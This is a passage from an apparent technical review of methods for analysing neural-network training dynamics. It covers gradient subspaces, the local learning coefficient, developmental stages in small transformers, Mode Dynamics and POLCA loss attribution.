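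These results don't rule out training in a small subspace of some other kind. Song and colleagues point to an experiment that trained ResNet8, a small image classifier, within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experimenters had found those dimensions by applying PCA to points sampled along a training path. In the valley above, PCA would give a direction close to y, the direction of progress, while selecting by curvature would give x. But PCA could find the useful subspace only after some training.

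*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) divides weight space by how strongly a change in the starting weights affects the final ones. Restricting training to about 750 of the most sensitive dimensions, or about 1,000 of the least sensitive, did little harm to the final test loss, but restricting it to the "bulk" between them failed. This bulk is a different subspace from the flat directions of the loss, so this result does not conflict with Song and colleagues' finding.

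### When the gradient lines up with the sharp directions

Alignment changes during training. In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) worked out how it depends on the step size. They analysed a bowl-shaped loss in any number of dimensions, with a set of sharp directions and a flatter bulk, and with random noise added to the gradient at each step.

Far from the valley floor, a small step covers a larger fraction of the remaining distance in the sharp directions than in the flat ones, so the gradient turns towards the bulk. Near the floor, little distance remains and noise pushes the weights back up the walls, which turns the gradient towards the sharp directions again. Deng and colleagues calculated a critical step size that separates the two cases and depends on the current position, the curvatures and the noise. On average, alignment falls with steps smaller than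 this and rises with larger ones, unless it is already very close to 1, in which case it falls whatever the step size. If training starts far from the minimum and uses a constant step size, alignment therefore falls at first and later settles at a higher level.

They simulated this with 500 dimensions, 50 of them sharp, for 30,000 steps. In every run, alignment fell and then rose, and it ended closer to 1 when the curvature gap between the sharp and flat directions was larger. For small steps and equal noise in every direction, the theory gives the final alignment as the sum of the sharp curvatures divided by the sum of all curvatures. If the 450 flat directions have curvature 1, the final alignment is 0.36 when the 50 sharp ones have curvature 5 and 0.98 when they have curvature 500.

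A second result explains why Dom-SGD fails. When the update keeps only some directions, the expected loss falls only if

η < 2 Σλ²c² / (Σλ³c² + Σλκ²)

where the sums run over the directions kept, λ is the curvature, c is the distance from the minimum and κ² is the variance of the noise. At the point (0.01, 0.5) in the two-weight valley, the limit is about 0.00008 for the sharp direction and 0.4 for the flat one. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them, so steps along x raise the loss on average and steps along y lower it. Deng and colleagues proved that such a range of step sizes exists for almost any level of alignment when the gap in curvature is large enough and the loss is still well above its minimum.

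This model leaves out how the curvature of a real network changes as the weights move. The theory also assumes that the number of sharp directions grows in proportion to the total number of directions, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues found about ten among many thousands or millions. With ten sharp directions among a million and a curvature ratio of 1,000, noise of equal size in every direction would produce an alignment of only 0.01. To explain the alignments near 1 in practical networks, the remaining directions must be almost perfectly flat, or the noise must be concentrated in the sharp ones.

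### Telling movement from sampling noise

Following a subspace from checkpoint to checkpoint is also difficult because two estimates of it can differ even if it hasn't moved. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examines this problem in GaLore, a method that saves memory when training language models. For each weight matrix, GaLore finds the strongest directions in the gradient from one batch, updates the weights only along those directions for a while, and then recomputes them. These are singular directions of the gradient and are not directly related to curvature.

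At each refresh, the 128 strongest directions seemed to have turned a long way. Thomas checked this with a matched control, splitting one batch into two halves at the same training step and finding the directions separately for each half. Differences were measured on a scale from 0 (identical subspaces) to 1 (entirely perpendicular ones). In Pythia-160M, the two halves differed by 0.725 and estimates from before and after a full refresh interval differed by 0.742, so nearly all of the apparent turning was present without any training in between.

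Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible across the two halves. The others were unstable for the same reason that two modes of equal size are interchangeable. Near the 128th direction, neighbouring directions differed in strength by about 0.5%, so a slight change in the data could reshuffle them. Averaging over more batches did not fix this, because the weak directions contain real signal with no clear gap in strength. Thomas saw the same pattern in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

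This is consistent with the stable subspace that Gur-Ari and colleagues reported. Thomas also found a small group of strong directions, at most about 20, that held half of the squared gradient. But a subspace recorded with more directions than the data can determine will seem to turn constantly. A split-batch control takes little compute and shows how much of the turning to discount.

### What one logged number retains

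The most extreme reduction keeps a single number per step. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, measured the distance between every pair of snapshots from a training run, then placed the snapshots along a line that preserved those distances as well as possible. With ordinary straight-line distances, this method gives the same coordinate as the first principal component, so a smooth curve in that coordinate is as uninformative as one in a PCA plot.

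In their main and more demanding test, they trained a digit classifier with about 50,000 weights from pairs of starting points that differed by at most 0.00000001 in each weight. At some learning rates, these differences grow exponentially, which is the mark of chaos. The single number reproduced this growth, and it showed training changing from stable to chaotic at learning rates similar to those found with the full set of weights.

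They also used it to estimate how long two nearly identical runs take to become unrelated. These times had a correlation of 0.69 with estimates from the networks' test accuracy, so the two share about half their variance. Jiménez-González and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that accuracy can stay the same while the weights change. They may be right, but then comparing the new estimate with accuracy does little to validate it. The experiments covered one small network trained without random batches.

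Most training runs already log the loss and the weight norm, which is the length of the weight vector. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tried to recover a number of dimensions from such a log. They group values a fixed interval apart, often 20 at a time, and treat each group as the coordinates of a point. They then measure how quickly the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance increases. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

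The method works well when the answer is known. For a sum of four tones whose frequencies are multiples of one another, the estimate was close to 1, because the position in one cycle determines everything else. For four unrelated frequencies, it was close to 4. Karlov and Kravatskiy also trained a recurrent network to trace a figure eight repeatedly, and the activation of a single neuron gave an estimate close to 1. PCA can give a different answer in such cases, because a point moving around a circle needs two principal components even though one angle specifies its position.

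These successes depend on motion that keeps returning to the same places. A training run may pass through each region of weight space only once, so an estimate from its log may not correspond to any real dimension. Karlov and Kravatskiy therefore compared the estimate with direct measurements of the weight updates. When they froze all but the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the estimate from the weight norm fell and the updates became concentrated in fewer directions, as expected. The estimate also fell when they held half the weights of a smaller classifier at zero, but the updates spread over more directions. A drop in the estimate is therefore not enough to tell whether the updates have become more or less concentrated.

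Simpler statistics also did at least as well at detecting changes in training and warning of loss spikes. Karlov and Kravatskiy compared the dimension estimate with a simpler statistic, the average absolute change in the weight norm from one step to the next. When they changed the small classifier's training at a fixed step, each detected all but one of the strong changes, but the simpler statistic typically took half as long. When they varied the timing, the simpler statistic detected every change without false alarms, while the dimension estimate missed some changes and raised false alarms in unaltered runs. In a transformer, the dimension estimate warned of 22 of 23 sudden loss spikes, and a basic measure of the loss curve's roughness warned of all 23 with the same rate of false alarms.

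## What does the path of a network's outputs show that its loss curve hides?

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, every output stays the same even though many weights have changed. This makes distances between weights hard to interpret, especially across separate training runs. Comparing outputs avoids this problem, but it misses anything that affects only later learning, such as the loss-invisible quantities that Ger and Barak found in recurrent networks.

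Like the path, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, but it reduces them to a single number. The path can show how two networks with the same loss differ, and whether a network's behaviour is changing in ways that a smoothly falling loss doesn't reflect.

### Measuring distances between predictions

Mao and colleagues, who described image classifiers by the probabilities they assign to labels, measured the distance between two networks as

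d = −(1/N) Σ ln(Σ √(pq))

where p and q are the two networks' probabilities for the same label. The inner sum covers the possible labels, and the outer sum covers the N images.

Suppose there are two images and two possible labels. Network A gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and network B gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Both networks have a loss of 0.51, but the distance between their outputs is 0.17. Each is 0.26 from a perfect network, which gives every correct label a probability of 1. The distance to the perfect network is always half the loss, so a loss curve shows only how far the path is from the perfect network.

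### Similar paths in different networks

Mao and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, batch size, regularization, data augmentation and starting weights. They saved about 70 checkpoints per run, which gave them 151,407 points. They mapped these points into fewer dimensions using a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between all pairs of points. Three dimensions captured 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the reduced map preserves those distances, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions captured 84%. The project took about 60,000 GPU hours.

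These percentages aren't comparable with explained variance. A single random walk would score about 92% in three dimensions, by the formula of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein. But thousands of unrelated walks would score close to zero, because each would need its own directions. The 76% therefore shows that the runs have something in common.

Some of this was inevitable, since most runs started near "ignorance", where all labels are equally likely, and ended near the perfect network. The route between these points is more informative. On the shortest route, the probability of every correct label rises at the same rate, so a network following it would make no training errors from the start. All the networks instead took longer routes that resembled one another. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late.

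The first axis of the map roughly follows the distance to the perfect network, and therefore the loss. Separation along the second axis reduces the calculated distance between two points, so networks can look far apart on the map and still make nearly the same predictions. Mao and colleagues call this axis "time-like", by analogy with relativity, but it does not measure training time. They give no particular meaning to the third axis.

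Architecture separated the paths most clearly, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Learning rate and weight decay made little difference. A large residual network followed much the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of updates. This similarity would be hard to see in their loss curves. On test images, three dimensions captured less of the stress (63%) and the architectures were further apart. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

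### Essential dynamics

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used the outputs of two small transformers to look for stages in their training. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000 weights, performed regression in context. It received pairs of inputs and outputs produced by an unknown linear rule and had to predict the output for the next input.

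Their method, essential dynamics, takes its name from a technique for studying how proteins move:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs.
2. Run every checkpoint on those inputs and write its outputs as one long column of numbers.
3. Put the columns side by side in order of training time and apply PCA.
4. Smooth the resulting path and plot each pair of leading components.

Hoogland and colleagues looked for cusps and vertices in these plots. At a cusp, the path stops and may turn suddenly. At a vertex, it briefly follows a circle around a fixed point. The curve y = 1 − x², for example, has a vertex at its tip, where it follows a circle of radius ½ centred on (0, ½).

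That curve is a parabola, but the first two components of a random walk also trace one, so a vertex in one plot is no evidence of a stage. Explained variance doesn't distinguish the two either, because the language model's first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, almost the same as the 61%, 15% and 7% for a random walk.

Hoogland and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a turning point as a "form" only if it appeared at the same time in every pair of components and around a consistent centre. An ideal random walk fails this test, because when its first two components reach the tip of the parabola, the plot of the first against the third is almost straight. A form is therefore better evidence than a single bend, but real paths are noisier and less regular than an ideal walk, so it still needs support from other evidence. Running the same procedure on simulated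 random walks would help by showing how many forms appear by chance.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already seen a similar bend in transformers with up to 13 billion weights. Hoogland and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can scale up, but a random walk of any size would also bend.

### The local learning coefficient

For a second view of the same checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, which describes the loss around a given set of weights. Starting from a minimum, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

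V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient (in some cases there is also a logarithmic factor). Halving ε therefore divides the volume by 2^λ. The table shows how this works with a single weight w.

| Loss near the minimum | Effect of halving ε on the range of good weights | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | Shrinks to 71% | ½ |
| 1000w² | Shrinks to 71% | ½ |
| w⁴ | Shrinks to 84% | ¼ |
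| Doesn't depend on w | Stays the same | 0 |

The second loss is a thousand times as sharply curved as the first but has the same coefficient. If a network has d weights and the loss is quadratic in every direction, the coefficient is d/2. Unused weights lower it, and so do directions in which the loss is unusually flat around its minimum. The coefficient therefore measures a solution's complexity, and it is lower for simpler solutions.

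Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead started from each checkpoint and took small, noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the starting weights. Their estimate is the average loss over these steps minus the loss at the checkpoint, multiplied by a constant. If many nearby settings of the weights are almost as good, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

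The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is rarely at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and it is still unclear why. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their method goes beyond its theoretical foundations.

Estimating the coefficient also takes a lot of computing time. Doing so at every checkpoint of the language model took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU, although a version with fewer samples took only about two TPU hours per run. The time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so even the version with fewer samples would need nearly 5,000 TPU hours for a model with 7 billion weights.

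### From plateaus to stages

Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off. This divided the language model's training into five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses word order and learns common phrases |
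| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Starts to form heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Forms induction heads and learns from context |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None found |

The loss fell in every stage, so its direction doesn't show that the model briefly became simpler between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The two forms from essential dynamics, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, were close to stage boundaries, but two other boundaries had no form nearby. In the regression model, one form was at step 168,900, in the middle of a stage and about 150,000 steps before the next boundary.

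The evidence from other measurements is more convincing. Removing word-order information from the language model barely affected its performance until about step 900, when it began to hurt. The attention patterns of induction heads appeared in the fourth stage, just as the model's predictions began to improve with more context. The measures of induction and context use came from earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, so they were not tailored to these boundaries. But Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after finding the stages, which makes some matches easier to find.

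The regression model is the best example of what a loss curve can hide. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss fell by only 0.12 while its coefficient fell by 56. The model kept improving on typical inputs, so its ordinary test loss showed steady progress, but it got worse on unusually large ones. During the same period, many of the weights that scale its final activations dropped to zero.

A revised version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), no longer uses essential dynamics and bases the stages on the coefficient alone. Across five runs with different random seeds, the language model went through the same first four stages and the regression model through the same five. Two standard measures of curvature missed three of the regression model's four boundaries. However, the boundaries depend on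 how often one saves checkpoints, how much one smooths the curve, and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in behaviour or the other way round.

### A general solution that does not last

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) returned to PCA of outputs but applied it to many runs at once. They trained 24 transformers, each with 2.65 million weights, on in-context linear regression. The models started from identical weights and differed only in the number of linear rules in their training data, which ranged from one to 32,768. One of the models instead got a new rule every time. Each run took three to four TPU hours.

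A model can solve this task by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule. It can also memorise the training rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples it has just seen. Memorisation gives a lower loss than ridge regression on the training rules but fails on new ones.

Carroll and colleagues ran every checkpoint of the 24 models on the same 512 sequences and applied PCA to the combined outputs. The first component mostly followed the loss on those sequences. The second separated ridge regression from memorisation, even though they had left both ideal solutions out of the PCA and only added them to the plot afterwards.

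Models trained on very few rules went straight to memorisation, while those trained on at least 362 went to ridge regression and stayed there. Models trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation. Carroll and colleagues call this temporary solution transient ridge. An earlier study had noticed it in the loss on new rules.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a turn like this could be an artefact of PCA, but they trust it because the loss on new rules reached its minimum at the turn and then rose. For the model with 128 rules, the minimum came at step 14,700 of 150,000. Comparing models also helps, since those with more rules reached ridge regression without turning back in the same PCA. The two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, far less than in the study of stages, but the evidence for what they represent is better. One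 weakness is that the picture changed noticeably depending on whether checkpoints were saved at equal intervals or more densely early in training.

Why would a model first learn a solution that it later abandons? Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off between loss and complexity, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lower value of

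nL + λ ln n

where L is its loss and λ its learning coefficient. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than memorisation and a coefficient 20 lower. The theory then favours ridge regression up to about 20,000 examples and memorisation after that. If the gap in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 43,000 examples.

Adding rules should reduce the gap in loss and make memorisation more complex, and both would delay the switch. The measurements broadly agree. Among models that memorised, the coefficient rose with the number of rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where transient ridge began. But above 32 rules it stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. The theory also implies that every model with a finite number of rules should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with the most rules never did. This may be because gradient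 descent is not Bayesian inference, or because the models lacked the capacity or training time to switch.

### One attention head at a time

A coefficient for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore estimated it separately for each of the 16 attention heads in the two-layer language model. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. They estimated each head's refined coefficient by varying only that head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text, which shows how much the head matters for that text.

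The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head that Wang and colleagues had identified from attention patterns and from the effect of disabling each head. For example, induction heads and heads that memorise common combinations of tokens formed separate groups. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the estimated values are accurate, but they expect the ranking of the heads to be right.

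The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it had partly specialised in code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head and examined where the predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these places more often involved punctuation and special characters. The curves on code also suggested that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other. A second test, which measured how well the model used context with one of the two heads disabled, gave the same order.

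The refined coefficients also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. They measured the loss on text that contains only simple token combinations, generated by a one-layer transformer. The coefficients of several first-layer heads on this text began to fall at about the third stage, although disabling those heads had suggested that they memorised token combinations throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads were giving up some simple combinations to help second-layer heads with more complex ones.

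They tested this on a second-layer head that matches opening and closing brackets. Matching nested brackets should require help from the first layer, while matching a single pair should not. Disrupting only the signal from the first-layer heads to this head increased the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training when they expected the heads to change roles. For single pairs, the same disruption did some harm during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training.

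## Can movement along a few weight directions explain what a network learns?

Neither the path of a network's weights nor the path of its outputs is enough to show which weight movements changed its behaviour. Two recent methods connect weight movements to their effects. Honarvar's Mode Dynamics divides the change in a network's outputs among the modes of its weight trajectory. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced POLCA, which divides the change in loss on each example among directions of high curvature.

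### Why effects have to be added up along the path

Take a network with only two weights that computes f = abx. During training, both weights grow from 0.1 to 1, so the output grows from 0.01x to x, a change of 0.99x. Could we have predicted this from the network's sensitivities at the start? The output changes at a rate of bx as a moves and ax as b moves, and at the start both rates are 0.1x. Each weight moves by 0.9, so the prediction is

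0.1x × 0.9 + 0.1x × 0.9 = 0.18x

which is less than a fifth of the true change. The sensitivities grow along with the weights. When both weights equal s, a small movement ds in each changes the output by 2sx ds, and adding up these changes from s = 0.1 to s = 1 gives (1² − 0.1²)x = 0.99x. The more often we update the sensitivities, the closer we get:

| Where we measure the sensitivities | Predicted change |
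|---|---|
| Only at the start | 0.18x |
| At the start of each of 9 equal steps | 0.90x |
| At the start of each of 90 equal steps | 0.98x |
| Continuously | 0.99x |

The two weights move along a straight line, so a single mode describes all of their movement. Even so, a step of fixed length along that mode has ten times as much effect at the end as at the start. Honarvar calls this path dependence. Different routes to the same final weights give the same output, and the total is always 0.99x, but the route affects how much of that total is attributed to each weight. If the weights grow together, 0.495x is attributed to each. If a finishes growing before b starts, 0.09x is attributed to a and 0.90x to b.

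The starting sensitivities would be good enough if the weights hardly moved, a regime called lazy training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an approximation lasts in a language model with 150 million weights. At every tenth of the run, they made a linear approximation of the model and trained that instead, counting it as accurate while it predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The results suggest that sensitivities go out of date fastest early in training. Approximations made 10% and 20% of the way through were accurate for at most 0.3% of the run, while the one made at 90% was accurate for the entire final tenth.

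*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had already used a sum along the path to credit each weight with part of the fall in loss. Its method, loss change allocation, calculates a weight's share at each step by multiplying the gradient of the training loss for that weight by the change in that weight. A negative share means the weight helped reduce the loss. To allow for curvature, the method averages the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, counting the middle one four times. The shares then add up almost exactly to the real change in loss.

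In small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect helped lower the loss at a typical step. No group of weights helped consistently, and in one residual network the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. The patterns were clearer when Lan and colleagues added up each weight's share of the change in loss within each layer. Over ten runs of that network, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss, while all the others lowered it. The movement of single weights is therefore too noisy to explain much about learning, which is a reason to look at directions in which many weights move together.

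### From weight movement to output change

Mode Dynamics writes each update as a sum of modes multiplied by their amplitudes, vₜ = Σₖ aₖ,ₜ uₖ. It then uses the Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. The effect of one unit of movement along mode k on the output for input x is

φₖ(x, θₜ) = J(x, θₜ) uₖ

and the mode's contribution at that update is aₖ,ₜ φₖ(x, θₜ). The effect φₖ changes during training because the Jacobian depends on the current weights. The Jacobian of a language model would be enormous, but a program can calculate its product with one direction without ever writing out the table.

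Adding the contributions of all the modes gives approximately the change in output at one update, and adding these changes over all updates gives the total change since the start of training. When checkpoints are far apart, Honarvar evaluates the effects at several points on the straight line between them. The network may never have had the weights at these interpolated points.

The reconstruction can then use only some of the modes. Honarvar scores it with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared variation in the real outputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, one that does only as well as a constant scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

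The first test used small networks, with 193 weights in the main version, that learned to reproduce the curve sin x. Across 15 runs, ten modes reconstructed the change in output up to epoch 20,000 with an average R² of 0.998. Ten random directions did poorly on average. So did a version that used the same modes and amplitudes but kept the Jacobian from the start of training, as the abx example would suggest. Late in training, the ten-mode reconstructions became less accurate and varied more between runs.

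A second test used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, with 730,000 weights each. Fifty modes accounted for only 44% of the squared weight movement, but they reconstructed the change in output on new images with an R² of 0.91. As a control, Honarvar shuffled the entries of the modes within each weight matrix and randomly flipped their signs. This preserved the amount of movement in each matrix but changed which weights moved together, and the average R² fell to −0.91. But adding modes didn't always help. In the one run where Honarvar tried different numbers of modes, the first ten gave a negative R².

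### How many modes produce the change

To measure how widely the output change is spread over the modes, Honarvar squares each mode's contributions, adds them up over inputs and outputs, and divides by the total for all modes. If ρₖ is the resulting share of mode k, the participation ratio is

PR = 1 / Σₖ ρₖ²

The participation ratio gives an effective number of modes without requiring a cut-off. Four modes with equal shares have a ratio of 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the ratio is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9.

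Honarvar trained 675 small transformers on three tasks: copying a token they could see, induction, and memorising a random label for each sequence. All of them reached perfect accuracy on their training data, but the average participation ratio was 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for random labels. The number of layers affected the ratio less than the task did. Mode Dynamics does not explain why memorising random labels should involve more modes than copying.

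The participation ratio can't show whether a few modes are enough to reconstruct the output, because contributions can cancel. Suppose one mode raises an output by 10 and another lowers it by 9. The participation ratio is almost 2, but the output changes by only 1. Keeping only the stronger mode would predict a change of 10. Honarvar therefore measures the accuracy of each reconstruction separately.

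### Training without the leading modes

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the network needed those modes to learn, so Honarvar tested this by preventing the weights of small transformers from moving along them. The transformers were trained on an induction task. Each sequence contained an anchor token followed by a target, along with two other tokens, and ended with the anchor again. The network had to predict the target. Training used 864 of the 1,080 possible sequences, and testing used the other 216. The test sequences contained anchor-target pairs seen in training, but with other tokens around them or in different positions.

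Honarvar first trained a one-layer transformer with 13,472 weights normally and ranked its modes by their effect on the outputs for the training sequences. A second run began from the same weights. At every step, it removed the part of the gradient that lay along the top one, three or five modes:

g → g − UUᵀg

where the columns of U are the chosen modes. The weights could therefore never move along those directions.

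One kind of control removed other modes that matched the leading modes' total movement as closely as possible but affected the output less. The other removed scrambled versions of the leading modes, with the same amount of movement in each weight matrix. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs after 7,000 steps. Without suppression, it was 95.7%.

| Modes removed | Leading modes | Modes with similar movement | Scrambled modes |
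|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 86.1% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Guessing at random among the three tokens in the sequence other than the anchor would score 33%, so the networks without their leading modes had learned little or nothing that worked on new sequences. None of them had reached 90% accuracy when training stopped at step 10,000, though they might have learned the task by another route with longer training.

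The scrambled modes are a weak control because a scrambled direction in a space of 13,472 dimensions has little overlap with the gradient, so removing it hardly changes training. The modes with similar movement are a better control, but their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 to 20 percentage points across the five runs. The matches may also have been loose, since a mode that moves much more than all the others has no close match. Still, removing the leading modes did more harm than either control in every run. The harm didn't grow steadily with the number of modes removed, and the experiment doesn't show why.

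Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tried the opposite, keeping the leading directions and removing the rest. The networks were small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 97 and showed grokking, meaning they first memorised the training examples and only much later began to get new ones right. In their attention matrices, one principal component accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance along the path. A random walk would give about 61%, but Xu compared the paths with simulated random walks and found the difference well outside the range of chance.

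When Xu restricted the gradient to 16 leading directions after step 500, none of 12 runs generalised. But restricting it to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, so this shows mainly that 16 directions are too few. In a milder and more informative test, reducing the gradient outside the leading directions by 75% delayed grokking by 20% to 25%, while partial reductions outside random directions made almost no difference. So the directions with most of the movement were not enough for learning. This is compatible with Honarvar's result, because a network can need both its leading modes and other directions.

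### Accurate logits, wrong predictions

Honarvar's largest test used Pythia-70M, with 51 checkpoints and therefore 50 modes. The outputs were the logits, a language model's scores for every possible next token. The model predicts the token with the highest logit. Honarvar ranked the modes by their effect on 128 passages of text and then tested them on 128 new passages, with all the settings fixed in advance.

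Twenty of the 50 modes reconstructed the change in the logits with an R² of 0.967. Yet the reconstructed model's top prediction didn't match the real model's on a single passage. An example with five tokens shows how an accurate reconstruction can give the wrong prediction:

| Token | Real change in logit | Reconstructed change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 10 |
| C | −6 | −6 |
| D | −6 | −6 |
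| E | −7 | −7 |

If all the logits start at zero, the real model predicts A and the reconstruction predicts B. The squared error is 2 and the squared changes add up to 302, so R² is still 0.993. This can happen because R² takes every logit into account, while the prediction depends only on which one is highest.

Pythia has 50,304 logits, so the correct token has far more competitors. An R² of 0.967 also leaves errors that are typically about 18% as large as the changes, which is enough to reorder the top tokens. The real model's prediction was never among the reconstruction's top 50 tokens. One possible reason is that R² also counts changes that are the same in every passage. If training raises the logits of common words and lowers those of rare ones, a reconstruction can score well by recovering this shift, even if it misses how the model responds to the particular passage.

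Which modes to choose also depends on the goal. The five modes with the largest effect on the logits gave an R² of 0.73 but matched none of the model's predictions. The five that moved most gave an R² of 0.13 and matched 9% of the predictions.

After the main test, Honarvar made two refinements. The first was to evaluate the effects at eight points instead of two between neighbouring checkpoints. All 50 modes together rebuild the weight updates exactly, so any errors in the full reconstruction are numerical. The full reconstruction matched 77% of the predictions with two points and 98% with eight.

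The second refinement used 101 checkpoints, which gave 100 modes. Eighty of them, evaluated at eight points, matched 64.1% of the predictions, while the complete updates matched 96.9%. For 88% of the passages, the real prediction was among the 80-mode reconstruction's top ten tokens. Leaving out the 20 modes with the least effect on the logits therefore changed about a third of the predictions. A few modes can summarise how Pythia's logits changed overall, but reproducing its next-token predictions requires most of them.

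Two controls on the original 50 modes failed, as they should. Using the Jacobian from the start of training gave an R² of −0.02, and scrambling the modes gave −0.89.

### Splitting the loss on each example

Mode Dynamics describes which movements changed the outputs, but not what the network learned from its data. Researchers who know which ability they are looking for can build a measure of it, such as the in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. Barez and colleagues explain that the subtraction removes most of the effect of the model's general competence, so the score changes abruptly as induction heads form, while the overall loss shows only a small bump. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to find such changes when nobody knows in advance what to measure.

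POLCA begins by choosing one direction at each of a series of checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, it takes the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. At each later checkpoint, it takes the sharpest direction that remains after removing those already chosen. Kangaslahti and colleagues expected these directions to be easy to interpret, because sharp curvature may mark a boundary between decisions. Because training often oscillates along sharp directions without making progress, they then discarded every direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

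The next step divides the loss change on each example among these directions. For example x and direction b, the main part is

(b · gradient of the loss on x) × (b · update)

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along b. If the gradient along b is −3 for one example and +2 for another, this movement lowers the first example's loss by 0.3 and raises the second's by 0.2. The average loss falls by only 0.05, which hides these larger changes. POLCA also adds a correction for curvature, equal to half the curvature along b times the squared movement. Measuring the curvature for every example would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues scaled the average curvature by how much each example's gradient changed. The correction made little difference in practice.

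Adding up these changes over time gives a curve for each example in each direction. The curves for an example needn't add up to its whole loss curve, since the weights also move in directions that POLCA leaves out. For each direction, a clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves. One example can therefore belong to several groups, which makes sense if it requires several skills.

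### Finding carries in an addition model

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task whose required skills they already knew. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add pairs of three-digit numbers and followed its loss on 5,000 output digits. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the thousands and tens digits each require a carry from the column to their right, and the other two don't. They wanted to see whether the clusters would separate digits that require a carry from those that don't.

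Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits mostly by their position. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51% of the digits involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best cluster involved a carry, and that cluster contained 74% of the carries that the algorithm placed in any cluster for that direction.

This comparison favours POLCA, because it clusters the digits once for each direction and so has many more chances to produce one very pure cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. Their tests with other directions are therefore more useful for judging the method:

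| Curves in the clustering | Purest cluster for carrying | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation for the 50 largest weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in random order | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

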